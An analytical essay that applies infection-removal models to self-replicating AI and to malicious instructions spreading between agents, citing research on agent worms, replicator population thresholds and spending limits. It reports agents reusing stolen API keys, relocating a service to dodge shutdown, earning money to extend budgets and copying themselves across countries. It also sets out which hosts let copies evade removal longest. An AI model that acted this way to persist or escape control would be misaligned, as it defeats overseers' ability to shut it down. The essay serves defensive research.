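A programme should report the share of infections left after 30, 180 and 365 days, with the number of hosts still under observation at each age. The 30-day figure mostly reflects the fast hosts. In the two-group example, it falls from 14% to 10% if their removal rate doubles, but hardly changes if the slow hosts' rate doubles. The one-year figure depends mainly on the slow hosts' rate. Age should be counted from the first sighting of the infection, because counting from the programme's own notice leaves out the time between the two.

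Comparing results by host type can reveal an effect that is hard to detect in the total. Suppose a trial has 1,000 infections in each arm and doubles the removal rate of slow hosts in one of them. After a year, about 48 infections remain in that arm and 69 in the other, a barely detectable difference of two standard errors. If the researchers know which 100 hosts in each arm are slow and compare only those, the same difference is about three standard errors. In the Mirai study, around half of the cameras and video recorders were still infected after 14 days, against about 20% of the routers and storage devices. The difference was not significant (p = 0.1), and the researchers could identify only 36% of the devices, but it suggests that a larger trial should compare these device types.

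In the Mirai study, 77% of infections ended after the provider emailed customers, but 74% ended without an email. Without an untreated comparison, the provider could have credited its emails with the full 77%. Leaving customers infected for a year to measure the tail would be hard to justify, and Çetin and colleagues limited the delay to 14 days for ethical reasons. A provider could instead introduce a programme on different networks at randomly chosen times, or follow networks that already send no notices, like the subsidiary in the Mirai study. Networks that send no notices may have different devices and customers, as the business network did.

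Totals for a whole network or country are a weaker test, and they showed no effect of the national anti-botnet centres on Conficker. *Beyond the Blacklist* gives one reason why website totals can mislead. A few sites receive a large share of all visits, so a single infection on a popular site can hide an improvement everywhere else.

Follow-up also has to distinguish clean hosts from infected but silent ones. On a typical day, Shadowserver and the honeypot each detected only about a tenth as many infected addresses as the darknet. With a 10% daily chance of detection, 11% of infected hosts would go undetected for three weeks.

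Even a year of follow-up may be too short to tell whether a removal programme has brought R0 below 1. After the slow hosts' removal rate has doubled, the area under the survival curve up to day 365 is 35 days, which gives R0 = 0.70 at β = 0.02. But 4.8% of infections remain on that day, and R0 is below 1 only if these last less than another 313 days on average. In the example they last another 500 days on average, so R0 is above 1.

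## Applying uneven removal to self-copying AI

Self-copying AI comes in two kinds, which cleanup affects differently. The first is an AI replicator, an AI system that can get copies of itself running on other computers. The second is malicious text instructions that pass between AI agents (models that act through software tools) and change what those agents do. The agents were already running before the instructions arrived, and they can keep running after someone deletes the instructions.

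### What removal means

| Event | AI replicator | Instructions spreading between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Ends the copy unless something restarts it | Only pauses the infection if the instructions are in saved files |
| Lost credentials | Ends a copy that runs on somebody else's account | Can block further spread but leaves the instructions in place |
| Exhausted budget | Stops the copy until it gets more money | Stops the agent, and the instructions return when it does |
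| Reset configuration | Ends the copy only if the reset deletes its software | Ends the infection, but the agent can catch it again |

An exhausted budget is the hardest of these to classify. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which discusses agents that pay for their own computing, points out that an agent without money "only goes bankrupt", because anyone can send it more later. Suppose a copy runs for ten days on average before its money runs out, and half of the copies that run out eventually get more. The average total running time is then 20 days, or 100 days if nine in ten get more. A modeller who counted the first stop as the removal time would use ten days in both cases.

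Deleting the original source of an infection may not end it either. In *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), coding agents kept a library of tools that they reused and rewrote. After the researchers removed the harmful tools they had planted, agents running on three of the six models tested stayed infected because their libraries now held copies the agents had written themselves. Shared documents can also preserve an infection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated assistants that never communicate directly and exchange only their users' files. Malicious instructions still reached 60–80% of the assistants in its larger simulations. Resetting one assistant does not clean those files, much as removing Retadup from a computer left the worm on USB sticks.

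### A projection for 40,000 agents

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, projected how malicious instructions might spread among 40,000 agents, about the number active on one open-source platform. They used an SIS model because an agent can catch the instructions again after a reset. The agents in their tests never removed the instructions themselves, so all removal in the model comes from outside, such as from an operator resetting the configuration.

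In each cycle of interaction, an infected agent meets k others and infects each with probability 0.63, the average success rate in the tests. Operators clear a share c of infections per cycle. Zhang and colleagues convert both figures to continuous rates,

β = ln(1 + 0.63k) and g = −ln(1 − c),

and the infected share settles at 1 − g/β if β is larger than g.

| Contacts per cycle | 5% cleared per cycle | 50% cleared per cycle |
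|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | dies out |
| 2 | 94% | 15% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% |

*Long-run share of agents infected, calculated from the formulas of Zhang and colleagues.*

They chose the two clearance rates to represent occasional and very aggressive oversight. Their conclusion that frequent cleanup alone cannot contain such an infection is too strong, because their formula predicts that, with five contacts per cycle, the infection will die out if operators clear more than 76% of infections each cycle. It is unknown whether anyone could do this, partly because they don't say how many hours or days a cycle lasts.

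The model also gives every agent the same chance of a reset, which matters most in the one case that dies out. With one contact and 50% clearance, β is 0.489 and g is 0.693. Suppose instead that nobody ever resets 10% of the agents, and that the others get reset a little faster, so that the average continuous rate stays at 0.693. Their rate is then 0.693/0.9 = 0.770, which clears 54% of their infections per cycle. In the steady state all of the neglected agents are infected, and the infected share i of the whole population satisfies

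i = 0.1 + 0.9 × βi/(βi + 0.770).

The solution is i = 0.20. The infection stays on about 8,100 of the 40,000 agents instead of dying out. Slightly more than half of these agents do get reset but then catch the instructions again.

The infection can persist even if the neglected agents are eventually cleaned. With the average rate held at 0.693, it persists if the slow tenth stay infected for more than about nine cycles on average. This assumes that the same agents are always the slow ones. If instead every infection, on any agent, had a 10% chance of never ending, all 40,000 agents would eventually carry the instructions permanently.

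### Recovery rates that differ by type

A model with more than one recovery rate already exists. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, describe how an unsafe plan might spread between sessions, each session being one agent at work on one task. They divide the sessions into types. The average number of type-b sessions that one affected type-a session goes on to affect is

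K_ba = (λ_ab/γ_a) × q_ab,

where λ_ab is the rate at which it passes material to type b, q_ab is the chance that the recipient adopts the plan, and γ_a is the rate at which type-a sessions recover. Recovery includes self-correction as well as a reset or quarantine from outside. R0 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix K, which is the factor by which each generation of affected sessions exceeds the last once the mix of types has settled.

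This handles uneven removal correctly if the types separate quick recoveries from slow ones. But Wu and colleagues' types are families of AI models, and how soon someone resets a session may depend more on who operates it than on the model family. Suppose sessions of one model family each affect 0.2 others an hour, and 90% recover after an hour on average while 10% take 50 hours. The mean recovery time is 5.9 hours, so R0 is 1.18. Treating the family as one type and averaging its recovery rates would give an R0 of 0.22.

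The matrix also accounts for which sessions pass work to which. If the long sessions in this example handed work only to long sessions, and the short ones only to short ones, R0 would be 10 instead of 1.18. Long-running agents that mainly work with one another could therefore sustain an unsafe plan even if the average session in the system recovers too soon to sustain it.

Wu and colleagues measured only part of one quantity in the formula. In their four main model setups, agents carried out harmful actions in 0–5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks where they inherited another agent's half-finished unsafe plan. The researchers did not measure contact or recovery rates. They warn that an agent that does no harm may have stalled, so the 5–60% of inherited-plan tasks without harmful actions cannot serve as a recovery rate.

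### A constant loss fraction for replicators

The clearest population model of replicators is in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026). It counts units, which are active AI systems that can help to add more units. A copied file that nobody runs therefore does not count, and a controller with several subordinate agents counts once. The population can grow by copying or by recruiting AI systems that were already running. It loses units when they run out of computing budget, lose access to resources, are detected, or are shut down.

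In the simplest version, each unit makes one independent attempt to add others in every interval of length τ. An attempt succeeds with probability q and then adds κ units on average, while a fraction μ of existing units is lost. The number of units N changes as

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ),

so the population grows if q is above the critical value μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka assume that μ does not depend on the size of the population, and suggest relaxing this because larger populations may attract more attention. They also assume that the mix of different units stays fixed as the population changes, which lets them describe all units by an average.

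The formula assumes a fixed mix of units, but uneven loss changes the mix. Let κ = 1, and suppose 90% of new units have a loss rate of 0.5 per interval and 10% have a rate of 0.01. The average rate is 0.451, so the formula puts the critical success probability at 0.451. But each unit keeps making attempts until it is lost, which takes two intervals on average for the fast-lost units and 100 for the others. The mean lifetime is therefore 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 intervals, and the population can sustain itself if q is above 1/11.8, or 0.085. An evaluator who measured a success rate of 20% and relied on the formula would wrongly conclude that the population could not sustain itself.

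The early changes in such a population would also be reassuring. The next table starts with 1,000 units in the same proportions and q = 0.2.

| Intervals | Uneven loss | Same rate for all, 0.451 | Same rate for all, mean lifetime 11.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 399 | 285 | 1,780 |
| 11 | 304 | 63 | 3,550 |
| 30 | 420 | fewer than 1 | 31,700 |
| 72 | 997 | 0 | 4 million |
| 100 | 1,770 | 0 | 101 million |

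*Expected number of units, starting from 1,000, with no limit on resources.*

Like the two-group outbreak, this population shrinks before it grows. It loses 70% of its units in the first 11 intervals and then grows by about 2% per interval, passing its original size after 72. By then about 65% of the units are long-lived, compared with 10% at the start.

A replicator that must save money before it can copy itself depends even more on its long-lived units. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that reproduce once their capital exceeds the cost of a new copy. If saving takes ten intervals, most units in the example are lost before their first attempt, yet the critical success probability rises only from 0.085 to 0.11. It would rise to 0.20 if every unit had the same constant loss rate and the mean lifetime were unchanged.

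Defenders can use the same dependence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists limits on total spending among the few measures available to an organisation that deploys agents, since nobody can enforce a shutdown everywhere once copies have spread. A spending limit works like the age limit on infections discussed for cleanup teams. At q = 0.2, a budget that ended every unit by its 38th interval would keep the population below the threshold, although only about 7% of units would reach the limit. The budget would not affect copies that pay from another account.

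### Cooperation and the critical population size

Crawley and Tanaka's main result concerns units that cooperate. If N units work on a shared attempt, its success probability p(N) rises with N, and q in the equation becomes p(N). They derive its form from a model of searching for a solution:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−b).

Here p₀ is the success probability that an evaluator measured with N₀ units, and b measures how much cooperation helps (they call it β). Growth now requires a minimum population,

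N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/b).

Below the critical size the population shrinks, and above it the population grows, even though each unit's ability stays the same. In the paper's worked example, a laboratory tests 16 units and finds a success probability of 10%, but growth requires 20%. With b = 0.035, the critical size is about 463 units, so a test of 16 or even 400 units would show a shrinking population.

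That figure is very sensitive to the loss fraction. With everything else unchanged, lowering the required success probability from 20% to 15% reduces the critical size from 463 to 82, and raising it to 25% increases the critical size to about 2,900. An error of a quarter in μ therefore changes the critical size roughly sixfold. Averaging uneven loss rates can produce a much larger error, as the gap between 0.451 and 0.085 shows.

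Even the correct mean lifetime is not enough to predict whether a cooperating population survives, because the early dip can take it below the critical size. Suppose that the two loss rates are the same as before, that 1,000 cooperating units succeed with probability 0.2, and that b is 0.1. The mean lifetime of 11.8 intervals gives a critical size of 260, so a population of 1,000 seems large enough to survive. But most of the units are short-lived, so the population falls below 260 during the seventh interval and is then too small to replace its losses. About 60 units are left after 100 intervals, nearly all of them long-lived, and they disappear slowly without adding any more. A population of only 300 units would have grown if all of them had been long-lived.

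This happens only if cooperation helps a good deal. With b = 0.035, the population dips to about 250 and returns to 1,000 after roughly 100 intervals. Crawley and Tanaka estimated b from published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, finding 0.025 to 0.069 on a software-security benchmark and 0.11 to 0.33 on a web-search benchmark. Neither benchmark tests whether agents can add units, and each estimate is based on three group sizes, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the formula is plausible.

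They also tried versions in which coordination becomes harder as the group grows. If unavoidable congestion makes very large groups less effective, their example population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,610 units. They offer the model as a framework for discussion and experiments, and say it does not show whether any current population is near a threshold.

### Inherited loss rates and a continuing supply

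So far each new unit has had a 10% chance of being long-lived, whichever unit created it. Replicators might instead pass on whatever made them hard to remove, such as the type of account or computer they use. If every new unit inherited its parent's loss rate exactly, the long-lived units would increase in number on their own once the success probability q exceeded 0.01, compared with the earlier threshold of 0.085. Ordinary worms can have a similar advantage if they spread mainly between neglected machines, but a replicator that can rewrite its successors' instructions has more ways to gain this advantage.

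Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, studies populations in which copies inherit traits and leave different numbers of descendants. A safeguard can shrink such a population while changing which lineages remain, as an antibiotic does when resistant bacteria survive. A cleanup team would then see the removal rate fall from one generation of copies to the next. In a fixed mixture of hosts, by contrast, a new infection is as likely to be short as earlier ones were.

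Cadotte also proves that unauthorised copies can accumulate even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average (R0 < 1), when a growing authorised population keeps producing them. Comparing R0 with the persistence threshold of 1 therefore doesn't reveal this accumulation.

Slow removal makes such a supply more serious. If ten unauthorised copies appear each day and make no further copies, their number settles at ten times the mean removal time in days. In the two-group example, that is 1,090 copies, whereas averaging the removal rates would give 111. If each copy also made an average of 0.5 further copies, the 1,090 would double to 2,180. Stopping the supply would be the first priority, but the long-lived copies already running would remain for years.

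### Neglected hosts and computing power

The critical value of 0.085 depends on a tenth of new units ending up somewhere they last a long time. The share could be higher, because neglected machines are often easier to break into, as with Conficker, and a replicator able to choose its hosts might look for places where nobody will notice it. It could also be lower, because a copy of an AI model needs far more memory and processing power than a worm does, and the forgotten machines in an office are usually old.

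| Share of new units that are long-lived | Mean lifetime (intervals) | Critical success probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 11.8 | 0.085 |
| 30% | 31.4 | 0.032 |

*Independent attempts with κ = 1 and loss rates of 0.5 and 0.01 per interval.*

Weak hardware can cancel the advantage of long-lived units even when it can run the model. If long-lived units worked at a tenth of the normal speed and made a tenth as many attempts, the critical probability for a 10% share would rise from 0.085 to 0.36, which is close to its value when there are hardly any long-lived units.

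The argument from computing power weakened in 2026. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at the AI company Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices, such as off-brand television boxes. In their evaluations, a model with nine billion parameters, small by current standards, got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware. They expect a replicator on such devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days, and hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. Small models still made mistakes when carrying out all the steps of replication in sequence, but Zhou and Freeman thought such models might be only months from managing it.

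Owners rarely check these kinds of devices. However, the Mirai infections at the Dutch provider were also on cheap devices and mostly ended quickly, which is a reason for some caution. A replicator would have to survive the restarts that clear Mirai, and its heavy processor use might slow the device and lead the owner to restart or replace it sooner.

A replicator can also do without powerful hosts by sending its requests to a commercial model through someone else's account. How long this works depends on how long the account goes unchecked. Fortune (2026) reports that unauthorised AI agents searched the web for exposed API keys (codes that let software use an online account) and reused them. An owner who watches the bill might cancel a stolen key within hours, while a forgotten key on a large company's account could work for years. Removal times could therefore be as uneven for keys as for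 machines, but the keys that last longest would not be short of computing power.

### How replicators differ from ordinary malware

In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems. The threshold calculations partly support this because they require only a copying rate and a distribution of removal times, but they also assume that copies are removed independently. A thousand copies with separate 1% daily risks of removal would lose about ten a day at first. If they all depended on one company's AI service, they might all survive for months and then disappear in an afternoon when the company closed the account. The average survival curve can be the same in both cases, but the second population may disappear before its long-lived copies can affect its growth.

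Copies that run their own model on many separate computers have no such common weakness. The Decoder describes a controlled test by Palisade Research in which an AI agent left working copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. In a real case, shutting them down would involve authorities in four countries, and the slowest could determine how long the population lasted.

The removal rate may also depend on how the replicator behaves. Constant-rate models treat the host as passive, but in tests reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), some agents tasked with keeping a service running moved it elsewhere when an automated process kept shutting it down. An agent short of money may also find more. In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with long-running agents on shrinking budgets, one agent sold a book of its essays for five dollars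 on day 85. That would not keep a large model running for long, but it shows that a spending limit need not determine how long an agent lasts if the agent is allowed to earn.

Conficker also resisted removal, but its defences stayed the same until its operators issued an update. If a self-copying AI changes its defences in response to each removal attempt, data from the first month of cleanup may be a poor guide to the second.

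### No measured removal times

No published study appears to have measured removal times for AI replicators in the wild. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a security expert named O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet released malware that copies a local language model from machine to machine. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI found instructions that copied themselves between agents, but only in simulations. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 were inside its systems for days before anyone detected them, but this is a detection delay rather than a removal time. Fortune quotes a researcher who saw signs that the agents that reused exposed keys were active both before and after the period first reported, so the length of that episode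 is uncertain.

The calculations for AI therefore test assumptions and are not forecasts. The loss rates of 0.5 and 0.01 are invented, and so is the assumption that nobody resets a tenth of the agents. The calculations show that uneven removal can reverse a model's conclusion, but they don't show how uneven removal would be.

Experiments with simulated populations could supply some of the missing figures, but counts of affected agents will not be enough. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted an SIS model to the spread of alarm through a simulated crowd of AI agents. The ratio of the transmission rate to the recovery rate was similar across runs, but the two rates could not be estimated reliably separately. Conficker's national counts left the same ambiguity. Experimenters can avoid this ambiguity in a simulation by recording when each copy starts, pauses and stops, and by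 continuing to track copies that have run out of money.
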